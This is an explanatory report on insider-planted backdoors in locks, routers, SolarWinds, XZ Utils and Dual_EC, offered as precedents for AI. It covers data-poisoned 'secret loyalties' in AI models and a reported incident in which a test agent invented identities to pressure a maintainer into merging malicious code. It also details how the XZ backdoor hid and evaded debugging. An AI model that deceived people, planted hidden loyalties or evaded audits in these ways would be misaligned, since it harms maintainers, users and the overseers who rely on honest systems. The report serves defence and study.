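# Insider-planted backdoors in software and hardware supply chains as precedents for AI

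## What an insider-planted backdoor is

A backdoor is a function deliberately hidden in a product that gives someone access or influence the product's users do not know about. An insider is a person or organisation whose legitimate role lets them change the product, such as a programmer, a volunteer who maintains shared code, a chip designer, or the manufacturer itself. Some insiders are honest at first, and others join in order to plant a backdoor. The supply chain is everyone and everything involved in making and delivering a product, including its programmers, the ready-made code libraries they use, technical standards, build tools, factories and distributors. A backdoor planted at one point in the chain reaches every user further along it.

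Electronic safe locks are an everyday example. The owner chooses a code and types it on the keypad to open the safe. Many of these locks also open to a second code, which the manufacturer sets and only the manufacturer is supposed to know. Wyden (2024), a US senator, asked the government's counterintelligence centre to warn businesses about these locks. Typing the manufacturer's code is the trigger, the condition under which a backdoor acts. The opening of the safe is the payload, what the backdoor does once triggered. Wyden attached to his letter a policy on the codes from Sargent and Greenleaf, an American lock maker. The company sells to businesses that build its locks into gun safes, cash machines and document safes, and to distributors who supply locksmiths. Because of this supply chain, the safe's owner has usually never dealt with the company that can open it.

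Whether such a code is a backdoor depends on what the owner knows. Sargent and Greenleaf says its codes are there to help customers, and their families, who lose their own. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines a backdoor as a deliberate construct, known to its implementer but not to the end user, that compromises the security the user believes the system has. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes tests of intent, consent and access, all of which a mechanism must meet to count. So the same code could be a backdoor in a safe that comes without explanation but a recovery feature in one whose manual describes it. Wyden complains that makers do not advertise the codes prominently, and that the Chinese government could force SECURAM, a Chinese company with a large share of the US consumer market, to hand over its codes. The US Department of Defense told his office that it prohibits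 such codes in locks approved for government secrets.

### How software reaches its users

Software goes through more steps than a lock does, and an insider can secretly add a function at several of them. Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A tool called a compiler translates this text into a compiled program, a long series of machine instructions that a processor can execute but that people can read only slowly and with special tools. A build is the whole process of turning source code into a finished product.

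Many projects keep their source code in a public repository, which also records each change and the account that made it. To release a new version, a project typically packs the source into a single file, the release archive, and other people build the software from that file. The archive should match the repository, but someone can add material while packing it, and a reader who studies only the repository will miss the addition. The code-hosting company GitHub noted in its security report, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), that attackers know that changes in repositories are reviewed, so they often try to tamper with software at its distribution points instead.

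One of the two main ways users can check what they receive is the digital signature, a number that the publisher computes from the file and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using the publisher's public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. But if someone plants a backdoor in a program before the publisher signs it, the signature will still be valid.

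The other check is the reproducible build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the product bit for bit. Several independent parties can then build the program and compare results, and OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* recommends treating any deviation from the agreed result as suspect. This exposes a backdoor that somebody added during the build on one machine. It doesn't expose a backdoor in the source code, because every honest rebuilder will reproduce it too. The definition also allows "source code" to mean either the repository or a source archive, so rebuilders could all get the same result from an archive that somebody had already tampered with.

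### Planted or accidental

Some backdoors are clearly deliberate. Thomas and Francillon list a D-Link router whose settings page skipped the password check for any browser that identified itself with a particular string. Read backwards, the string contains "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". Thomas and Francillon break each backdoor down into an input source (here the network connection), a trigger (the matching string), a payload (the jump past the password check) and a privileged state (access to the settings page without a password). In all eleven real products they analyze this way, the program contains an explicit instruction that leads from the trigger to the payload, and they conclude that the makers should be held accountable for it.

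Intent to write the code is easier to prove than intent to harm, though. Manufacturers often explain such discoveries as test access that someone forgot to remove, or as a convenient way to change settings remotely, and sometimes that may well be true. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on automated backdoor detection, counts forgotten debugging access as an unintentional backdoor. Under the definition used here, such access is a backdoor only if someone meant to hide it from users.

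A cleverer insider disguises the backdoor as an ordinary bug. Suppose a login routine reserves space for 80 characters and copies in the user name and password without checking their length. Longer input overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who composes it carefully can replace the address from which the program will continue, making it run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Programmers have often made this mistake, called a buffer overflow, by accident. If a programmer makes it deliberately, the same code is a backdoor, with the over-long password as its trigger. *2020 State of the Octoverse* uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised this way.

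Thomas and Francillon distinguish backdoors from accidental vulnerabilities by comparing what a system's developer had in mind, what the system actually does, and what the user expects. A backdoor exists in both the developer's mind and the actual system, while an accidental vulnerability exists only in the actual system. An analyst can take the system apart but can't examine the developer's mind, so when the path to the payload runs through a bug, the analyst can't tell from the program alone whether the bug was intentional. Thomas and Francillon call a construct a deniable backdoor when it looks like a bug but there are non-technical grounds for thinking it intentional.

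Such backdoors are not hard to build. Thomas and Francillon describe a demonstration by Andriesse and Bos, who altered the web server Nginx so that one function used two variables without first giving them a value, a very common programming error. The variables took whatever values an earlier function had left in the same memory, and a malformed web request could set those values.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial. A repository's change log can show when a suspicious line appeared and under whose name, as it did after a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. With closed software, an analyst can compare successive versions and ask whether a change had any legitimate purpose. Code is also suspicious if it only raises a user's privileges and never runs in normal use. Thomas and Francillon concede that all of this evidence rests on human judgement and is not proof.

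The ambiguity helps insiders more than anyone else. According to *2020 State of the Octoverse*, the most blatant sign of a backdoor is an attacker gaining the right to change a project's code, usually by hijacking an account. An insider already has that right, so this sign is missing, and a programmer who gets caught can credibly claim to have made a mistake. The same report found that 17% of a random sample of 521 security advisories concerned explicitly malicious behavior such as backdoor attempts. That figure can include only recognised attempts, so a well-made bugdoor would be counted among the other 83% as an ordinary flaw.

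### Who the insider is

An infiltrator joins a project to plant a backdoor and earns trust first, as the contributor who backdoored the compression software XZ Utils did between 2021 and 2024. The early work is real and often useful, so reviewing a newcomer's first contributions gives little warning.

A lone employee takes the job first and only later acquires a motive to plant a backdoor. In discussing AI companies, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) mentions ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, and points out that such a person already knows where the employer's monitoring has gaps. Colleagues can still catch a lone employee, because they aren't involved in the scheme and may read the code.

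That protection disappears when the organisation plants the function itself, as the lock makers do, because the internal reviewers then work for the planter. The people who might object are outside the company and can often examine only the finished product.

An outsider has to get past all the defenses that an insider is already allowed through. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and left a tool there. GAO, the US government's audit office, identifies the intruders as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. *SUNSPOT*, by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes how the tool waited for a build of the Orion network-management product to begin, swapped in one altered source file and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and sent it out through its normal updates.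 GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) gives an estimate of 18,000 customers who received the compromised software.

An intrusion of this sort and an insider's work have much the same result for the customer, a trusted product with a hidden function in it, but they require different defenses. Vetting programmers does not stop an outsider from breaking in, while a programmer authorized to change the source code can add the function there even if the build server is secure. The two categories can also overlap, since an intelligence service that cannot break in may recruit an employee.

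### Backdoors in AI models

Reading source code is the oldest defense against backdoors, but it has no direct equivalent for an AI model. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but its behavior lies in its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little in response to examples. Nobody writes a line that means "refuse this request" or "recommend that product". Banerjee and Aarne conclude that someone who adds chosen examples to the training data, a technique called data poisoning, can shape what the model does without leaving obvious traces in the finished system. A reviewer who opens the file of weights cannot tell by looking which numbers are bad.

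AI researchers have taken up this subject because they worry that somebody could use such methods to give a widely used model a hidden allegiance. Kwon, Davidson and eight co-authors published *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* in May 2026. Their companion paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, so a goal that a model picks up by accident in training does not count. Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that an attacker fixes an ordinary backdoor's trigger and response in advance, whereas a secret loyalty in its full form gives the model a goal and leaves it to judge when and how to act. Researchers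 have so far built narrow versions in experiments, including one described in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely to plant a real one, and rate company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. Among insiders they single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They also consider AI systems that have developed goals of their own and might tamper with a successor's training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds that several of these actors could work together. These are judgements about motive and opportunity, and no one has yet publicly documented a deliberately planted secret loyalty in a deployed model.

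### Questions to put to each case

One can ask the same questions about a backdoor in a safe lock, a router or a language model: whom the users trusted, where the function was hidden, what triggered it, who could use it, how long it lasted, and what exposed it.

In the safe-lock case, most buyers were trusting a lock maker they had never heard of. The backdoor is built into the lock's electronics, and a code entered on the keypad triggers it. Anyone who steals the codes could use it, as could any government that can demand them. Wyden's letter gives no start date for the practice. SECURAM itself partly revealed the codes' existence by publishing technical documents on its website that mention them.

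Backdoors that otherwise look alike can differ in who is able to use them. Anyone who found the D-Link string in the router's software could use it against any router of that type. A keyed backdoor works only for whoever holds a secret number, so a person who discovers the backdoor without the number still cannot get in. The US National Security Agency uses the term NOBUS, for "nobody but us", for weaknesses that it believes only it can exploit. Whoever plants a keyed backdoor can believe that users remain safe from everyone else, which is true as long as the number stays secret and nobody alters the backdoor to accept a different one.

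## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Other programs load its central library, liblzma, to compress or decompress data. Many basic parts of Linux systems use the library, including the tools that install other software. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan joined the project as a volunteer, became one of its two maintainers and released two versions containing a backdoor. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run any command on an affected server without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft programmer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it in March 2024, less than five weeks after the first bad release. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

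### How Jia Tan gained control

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils alone and unpaid for years. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, count around ten active people on the project's chat channel and think the community's small size was part of its appeal to an attacker.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the most detailed record of what happened next. Jia Tan sent a first patch (a proposed change) to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It only added a settings file for text editors. Another patch a month later dealt with a problem in reproducible builds. More patches followed, and Cox sees nothing wrong with them even in retrospect.

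In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the project's Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

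Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of these email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in data leaked from hacked websites. Cox thinks somebody probably invented the accounts to push Collin into sharing control. The evidence is circumstantial, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts. It's hard to tell how much the emails mattered, because Collin mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst of the pressure, in his reply to Ens's first, polite message. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, argues that even paid and unstressed maintainers are happy to get help from strangers. If so, a patient attacker could reach the same position in many projects without bullying anyone.

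By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes directly to the repository. On 18 March 2023, he released version 5.4.2, the first release that Cox credits to him. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) also dates his first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux list one in December 2022. Przymus and Durieux also say his involvement lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are two years and five months apart.

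Most of his work in that time was useful. Welsh and colleagues count more than 500 patches across several projects. According to Przymus and Durieux, the largest part of his work on XZ was documentation and translation, and he also answered users' questions and announced releases. Only eight of his commits (recorded changes to the repository) contained malicious code.

### The hiding place

Jia Tan split the backdoor in two and put each half where reviewers seldom look, because anyone reviewing a compression library would have questioned code for breaking into servers.

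The backdoor's compiled code was added to the repository on 23 February 2024, inside two test files. A compression project needs many damaged and unusual compressed files to check that its programs handle them properly, and people can't read these files as text. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the developers had stated in the project's notes that they had made many of the files by hand and had no better source code to offer. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, points out that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two new files.

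The other half was extra lines in a build script, which turned the test files into a working backdoor. Jia Tan left this script out of the repository and put it only in the release archive, which he published the next day as version 5.6.0. The difference looked normal because projects of this kind often add ready-made build scripts to their archives so that other people don't have to generate them. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) report in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that Jia Tan also added the script's name to the list of files that the repository software ignores, which kept it from being uploaded. Collin, who goes by Larhzu online, confirms in *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan created and signed both bad archives, and says that the test files do no harm without the script.

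When someone built XZ from the archive, the altered script unpacked a second, hidden script from one of the test files. The hidden script checked that the build was for Linux on the standard type of PC and server processor, used the usual GNU tools, and was part of making an installable package for Debian or for systems that use Red Hat's RPM format. If all these conditions were met, it extracted the compiled code from the other test file and added it to liblzma. A programmer who built XZ just to look at it, without making a package, would get a clean library. Freund suspects that the packaging condition was there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

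### From a compression library to the login program

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, the system administrators use to control distant servers. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Linux users mostly get their software from distributions, which are organisations that assemble a complete system from many separate projects. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, once it is ready. The modified OpenSSH server loads systemd's library, which loads liblzma, so code in liblzma runs inside the program that controls who may log in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't make this modification, so the backdoor couldn't reach the OpenSSH server on those systems.

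The backdoor then used a feature called ifunc to take over a function of the login program. With ifunc, a library can contain several versions of the same function and pick the one that best suits the processor. The code that makes the choice runs while the program is still loading. XZ had used ifunc only since June 2023, when someone called Hans Jansen proposed it to make the software faster. Collin reworked the change and Jia Tan merged it. Jansen's only other appearance on the internet was in 2024, to promote the backdoored release. Cox accepts that the ifunc change could have been an innocent improvement by itself.

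A program keeps a table of the addresses of the library functions it uses, and the OpenSSH server locks its table against changes once loading is complete. Starting early let the backdoor change the table before it was locked. The backdoor waited until the loader reached the function that checks signatures made with RSA keys, a common type of login key, and replaced that function's address with the address of its own code.

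From then on, every login attempt with an RSA key went through the backdoor. Lins and colleagues explain that it looked for a command hidden in the data the visitor had sent, and accepted it only if it came from the holder of a particular private key. It then ran the command with full administrator rights, before the visitor had logged in. For everyone else, it appears to have called the normal functions, so ordinary logins still worked. XZ was therefore a keyed backdoor, offering the same kind of exclusive access as the Dual_EC random-number generator.

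The backdoor also stayed inactive under conditions that suggested someone was examining the program. Freund found that it worked only if the server program had started from its usual location with a language setting present. It did nothing if settings for a terminal session or debugging the loader were present, and it could detect some debugging tools. A server that systemd starts automatically meets these conditions, but one that a programmer starts from a terminal to diagnose a problem usually doesn't. When Freund first started the server outside systemd, the delay he was investigating disappeared.

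### The checks it passed

The bad archives had valid signatures because Jia Tan was authorized to sign releases. Reproducible builds did not expose the change either, because the altered script was already in the archive that everyone built from.

Google's free OSS-Fuzz service feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to important open-source programs to make them fail. In March 2023 Jia Tan replaced Collin as the service's main contact for XZ, with Collin's approval. In July he asked Google to turn ifunc off in the service's test builds, because it conflicted with a tool that checks memory use. An automatic check marked the request ready to merge, since it came from a listed contact with a history on the project, and Google's staff quickly approved it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide for themselves which parts of their projects the service tests. The conflict was real,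 and Cox thinks the request may have been harmless in itself. A test build from the repository wouldn't have contained the backdoor in any case.

The distributions' own packagers accepted the new version without finding the backdoor. Debian added it to its development branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. Fedora shipped it in a development version and in the beta of Fedora 40, and openSUSE shipped it in Tumbleweed, a continuously updated edition that people use every day. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer on 27 February to get the release into Fedora 40. In late March Jansen asked Debian to adopt the second backdoored version, 5.6.1, and several more accounts with no history supported him. Debian adopted it two days later.

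A planned change to systemd may explain the hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the proposal on 5 March. Once distributions adopted the change, the backdoor would have lost its route into OpenSSH. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew this was coming and sped up the plan.

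Meanwhile, the software was producing visible errors. Gentoo users reported crashes on the day of the release. Cox attributes these to an ordinary bug in the ifunc change, since Gentoo's OpenSSH never loaded the library. From 4 March, testers of Red Hat's distributions saw warnings from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors in running programs. The warnings pointed to the function where the backdoor started. According to Freund, the backdoor relied on a layout of the program's memory that didn't hold on every system.

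On 5 March Jia Tan published what seem to be real fixes for the ifunc bug, citing Gentoo's report and a compiler bug. On 8 March he published a supposed fix for the Valgrind warnings, which Cox calls a misdirection. The next day he made the real fix by replacing the two test files that contained the backdoor, and released version 5.6.1. He said he had generated the old files from random data on his own machine and had used a fixed random seed for the new ones so that he could recreate them later, which sounded like good practice. His explanations were convincing partly because a real bug in the same part of the code was causing trouble at the same time.

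### How Freund found it

Freund was using Debian's development version and had noticed over several weeks that SSH logins used a lot of processor time. He had also seen Valgrind errors. He timed a login attempt with a user name that didn't exist, which the server should reject quickly. The rejection took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The extra half second came mostly from the backdoor searching lists of function names in memory for the ones it needed.

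At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package. He recorded which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, looked for the point where the two runs diverged, and traced the cause to the XZ release itself. He told Debian and the other distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day. Debian immediately went back to an older version of XZ and then rebuilt the machines it uses to build software. Lins and colleagues have no evidence that the attackers ever used the backdoor.

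Some people concluded from this that openness had worked, since a curious user could trace strange behavior to its cause. Others concluded that only extraordinary luck had prevented a disaster. According to LWN, both are right. The luck was that Freund happened to notice a delay. If the backdoor's search had taken only a few thousandths of a second, he would have had no delay to investigate. He would still have had the Valgrind errors, but other people had seen those and accepted Jia Tan's explanation. None of the routine checks on XZ or on the distributions caught the backdoor, and Freund writes that he isn't a security researcher.

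### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains why the simplest proposal, rejecting any release archive that differs from the repository, fails in practice. Legitimate archives often differ too, because maintainers add manuals and ready-made build scripts to them.

Distributions could instead ignore the maintainers' archives and build directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing with XZ on the day Freund disclosed the backdoor. That would have left out the altered script and kept the backdoor inactive, but switching would be a large change. Of the roughly 61 Debian packages that Lins and colleagues examined, all of which popular server programs depend on, only 10 used the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers couldn't identify where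 the code came from for 9 packages, and the rest relied on archives that the maintainers had made or distributed separately.

Some distributions also need the archives for a technical reason. Malka is a developer of NixOS, which had shipped the bad version. NixOS has to build XZ very early because it needs XZ to unpack the source code of other basic tools. The tool that generates build scripts isn't available at that stage, so NixOS uses the archive, which already contains the scripts.

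Malka's solution is to build XZ again later, this time from the repository, and compare the two finished libraries. Extra manuals don't affect the library, so an untampered archive should produce an identical one. When he tried this on version 5.6.1, the libraries were identical, because the hidden script changes the library only if it detects a Debian or RPM build. Malka then added the setting that the script checks for to detect RPM packaging, and repeated the comparison. This time the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function that the other lacked. He admits in a footnote that he would not have discovered the backdoor without adding that setting. The check would probably have exposed the backdoor if Debian or Fedora had run it in their own build systems, but running it in NixOS would not have.

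It also needs software that builds reproducibly, since otherwise the two results would differ even without tampering. Malka tested 17 versions of NixOS's basic tools from 2017 to 2023. XZ was reproducible in all of them, but 12 of the versions included one or two packages that weren't. Malka also has to assume that an infected XZ present during the later build doesn't tamper with that build to make the results match. He thinks such an attack would be extremely complex.

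All of these methods depend on a difference between the archive and the repository. If Jia Tan had committed the altered script openly, both builds would have contained the backdoor and Malka's comparison would have shown no difference. Jia Tan evidently did not want to risk someone reading the script. But other harmful changes that he made openly did get through. In late February 2024 he changed the test that XZ's build system uses to check whether Landlock is available. Landlock is a Linux security feature that a program can use to limit its own access to files. The change contained a tiny typing error, so the test always failed and XZ was always built without the protection. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably just missed the error. This case is a reason not to rely on review alone, though one case can't show how often reviewers miss problems. Controlled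 tests of code review measure that better.

A defense against openly committed code has to look at what the code does. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) propose separating the stages of a build and giving each stage access only to the files it needs. Compiling a program, for example, shouldn't require its test files. Their small tool, Foreman, records the files each stage opens and checks them against a list of rules. For XZ, they gave it one rule, that the compiling stage must not open the folder of test files, and ran it on the backdoored version. Foreman reported exactly the two files that contained the backdoor. The check would have worked just as well if the script had been in the repository, because the compiling stage would still have had to open those files.

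Pappas and Gazzillo knew what they were looking for when they wrote the rule, which makes the result less impressive. They report that applying the same restriction to the stage before compiling, which examines the system and prepares the build, would have caused dozens of false alarms, because in XZ that stage opens test files for legitimate reasons. Someone also has to write the rules for each project, and in a small project that person could well be the attacker. An attacker who knew about the rule could hide the code in a file that the compiling stage is allowed to read.

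Lins and colleagues suggest running libraries such as liblzma in a separate process with few privileges. This too works wherever the malicious code comes from, because liblzma could no longer change the login program's memory. Browsers and Android already isolate risky components in this way. Isolation makes programs somewhat slower, but the greater obstacle is redesigning each program that uses the library. Where a program doesn't really need the library, removing it takes less work and gives the same protection. The systemd change would have done this for OpenSSH. LWN objects that an attacker who found this route closed would have chosen another.

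Lins and colleagues also want projects to store the commands that generate their test files instead of the unreadable files themselves. This would have removed the compiled code's hiding place, but XZ's developers had made many of their test files by hand and would have had to find a way to describe them.

Lins and colleagues' other suggestions concern people. A project can require a second person to approve every change. At XZ that person would have been Collin, who was short of time and apparently missed the Landlock error. He would never have seen a script that was only in the archive. Stronger login security for maintainers and public logs of every release help expose someone who has stolen a maintainer's account or key, but Jia Tan was using his own. Requiring new maintainers to prove their identity might have put him off, but Lins and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can steal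 identities or bribe the people they belong to, and that some developers of privacy software have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also recommend paying maintainers, who would then have more time for review and be more expensive to bribe.

### Who did it, and what remains

The analyses published in 2024 and 2025 don't identify the person or people behind the name Jia Tan. LWN considers it reasonable to suspect a state, given the patience and resources involved, but says this is speculation.

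The commits contain weak clues to Jia Tan's location. Each one records a time zone, and Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 of Jia Tan's 690 commits in the zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which includes China, Taiwan and the Philippines. The zone comes from a setting on the author's computer that anyone can change. Some people thought the few exceptions revealed the real location. But in an exchange with Bachmeyer (2024), Colomar corrected part of his analysis, saying that the recent commits in a zone two hours ahead of Greenwich seemed to be Collin's work, which Jia Tan had reorganised while keeping the original dates. Collin's review of the commits, on the Tukaani project site, gives a similarly innocent explanation for another commit that people had found suspicious.

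Welsh and colleagues analysed the style of Jia Tan's messages on the project's discussion pages, including sentence length, punctuation and tone. When a computer grouped the messages by style, two groups gave the clearest separation. One style was common in early 2023, the other predominated from mid-2023, and the first returned when the backdoor was inserted. The researchers suggest that two people may have shared the account, but one person's style can also change with mood or subject, so this is weak evidence at most.

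Copies of the backdoor were still in circulation in 2025. Many companies run software from Docker images, which are snapshots of a system that people download and build upon. The security firm Binarly searched Docker Hub, a public collection of these images. Its *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports 12 Debian images from March 2024 that still contained the backdoor, and more than 35 when images built on top of them are included. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only a small part of Docker Hub and only images based on Debian. Binarly asked Debian to remove its images, but Debian declined because they were outdated, as TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* also reported. The practical danger is limited, since an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to an image that is running an SSH server.

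### An AI agent and a maintainer, 2026

Przymus and Durieux warned in 2025 that AI language models could make it easier to earn a project's trust. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described a cruder attempt by an AI agent. The institute had been testing how well agents could solve a hacking exercise, and one tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project to complete it. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had given it internet access and turned off some of the safety filters that the public versions have. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means. The institute can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people,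 and it found no resulting harm. The invented supporters resemble Kumar and Ens, but the agent's whole campaign took place within four days, so the maintainer was judging code from strangers, whereas Collin was dealing with someone who had been helping him for more than two years.

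## The Dual_EC random-number generator and Juniper's firewalls

Dual_EC (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) is a method of producing random-looking numbers for encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security requirements for federal computer systems, included it in a 2006 standard. Anyone who holds a certain secret number can predict its output, and many cryptographers believe the NSA kept that number. In 2008 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls. In 2012 intruders replaced one of the constants in Juniper's code with their own, so that anyone holding a different secret number could decrypt the firewalls' traffic. Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015.

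### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A cipher protects a message only if eavesdroppers can't guess the key. Computers get most of their keys from a pseudorandom generator, a program that holds a small secret number, called its state, and calculates a long series of numbers from it. The numbers look random, but anyone who learns the state can calculate the same series and work out each new key, however strong the cipher is.

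The generator also produces numbers that the device sends out openly. Many protocols require each side to send the other a nonce, a random number used only once, so that no two sessions are the same. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *From Heartbleed to Juniper and Beyond* that one generator may supply both these public numbers and the secret keys. It must therefore stay unpredictable even to someone who sees part of its output, and engineers tend to assume it will.

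Green also explains why an intelligence agency might want to weaken only a product's random-number generator. Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, could alter its own cipher machines, but internet equipment comes from many competing companies. No agency can dictate how they all build it, though a government can require particular algorithms. Changes to a generator can also be small enough to get past a code reviewer, and they needn't alter the traffic in any way that an outsider would notice.

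In 1996, before Dual_EC became a standard, the cryptographers Young and Yung published a description of systems that leak their secrets only to whoever holds a particular key. According to Green, moving their design to elliptic curves and cutting off part of the output gives Dual_EC.

### How the generator works

An elliptic curve is a set of points whose coordinates, x and y, satisfy a particular equation. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve, so adding together s copies of a point P gives another point, written sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP. Finding s is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern encryption depends on its difficulty.

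Dual_EC uses a public curve and two public points on it, P and Q. From a state s, it calculates:

output = the x-coordinate of sQ

next state = the x-coordinate of sP

The next state then replaces s, and the generator repeats the calculation. An eavesdropper who sees the output can't work back to s without solving a discrete logarithm. But suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then:

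d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This person can compute the next state without knowing s, because multiplying the output point by d gives sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state. They can then run the generator forward and predict everything it will produce, although they can't recover what it produced earlier.

Dual_EC outputs only the last 30 bytes of the 32-byte x-coordinate, so the eavesdropper has to try all 2^16 (65,536) possible values for the first two. For each value they reconstruct the point, multiply it by d and check whether the resulting state predicts the output that follows. Two points share each x-coordinate, one with y and one with −y, but both lead to the same next state, so the eavesdropper can use either. A computer can do all this quickly.

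Each further byte the eavesdropper is missing multiplies the work by 256. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), the most detailed study of the Juniper case, estimates that the attack is practical only with at least about 26 of the 32 bytes. With only 20 bytes, the eavesdropper would have to try 2^96 values, which is far beyond any computer.

### A version small enough to check by hand

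The same trick works with whole numbers if one takes powers where Dual_EC multiplies points, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The designer picks Q = 5 and the secret d = 7, then calculates 5^7 = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 17. The designer publishes Q = 5 and P = 17.

Suppose the state is 3. The generator calculates 5^3 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and outputs 10. The next state is 14, the remainder of 17^3 = 4,913. An eavesdropper who sees the output 10 and knows that d is 7 calculates 10^7 = 10,000,000, which also leaves 14. The eavesdropper now has the next state, without having learned that the previous one was 3, and can predict that the next output will be 13, the remainder of 5^14.

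The method works because (5^3)^7 and (5^7)^3 are equal. In this example, anyone could find d by trying powers of 5 until one leaves a remainder of 17, which takes seven attempts. The real curve has roughly 2^256 possibilities.

### How it became a standard

Green tentatively dates the NSA's work on Dual_EC to 1998 and the start of standardisation to 2004. His timeline puts the final standard in 2007, and Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) puts it in 2008, but Checkoway and colleagues cite a version that NIST published in June 2006. Dual_EC was one of four generators in the standard. Critics complained that it was very slow, and the other three attracted no comparable controversy.

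In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, gave a short talk at the CRYPTO conference showing that Dual_EC, a generator in NIST's new standard, could have a backdoor. Anyone who knew d, the secret number relating the generator's two constants, P and Q, could recover its internal state from a single output. The NSA had supplied the Q that the standard recommended, so it was the obvious candidate to know d. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard anyway.

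The warning got much more attention in September 2013, when the *New York Times* published an article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The article strongly implied that the NSA had engineered a weakness in a 2006 standard, and said that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007. It didn't name Dual_EC, but the description fits nothing else the researchers discuss. Other reports quoted an NSA memo that called the effort to get the algorithm adopted a "challenge in finesse". NIST withdrew its recommendation that month and revoked its support for the algorithm in 2014, telling Bloomberg that it no longer fully trusted the assumptions behind the algorithm.

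Reuters reported later in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security, a leading encryption company, $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in one of its products. Other companies built that product into their own. RSA replied that it would not have knowingly installed a backdoor, according to a later Reuters article carried by Claims Journal. If that is right, RSA was an honest supplier that unknowingly passed on a weakness.

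The default setting was worth paying for because many products included Dual_EC without using it. Bloomberg reports that Microsoft and Cisco used other generators by default. The free encryption software OpenSSL also included Dual_EC, at a sponsor's request. Steve Marquess, a manager of the project, wrote in 2013 that he hadn't thought anyone "would be stupid enough to actually use it".

### What is proved and what is inferred

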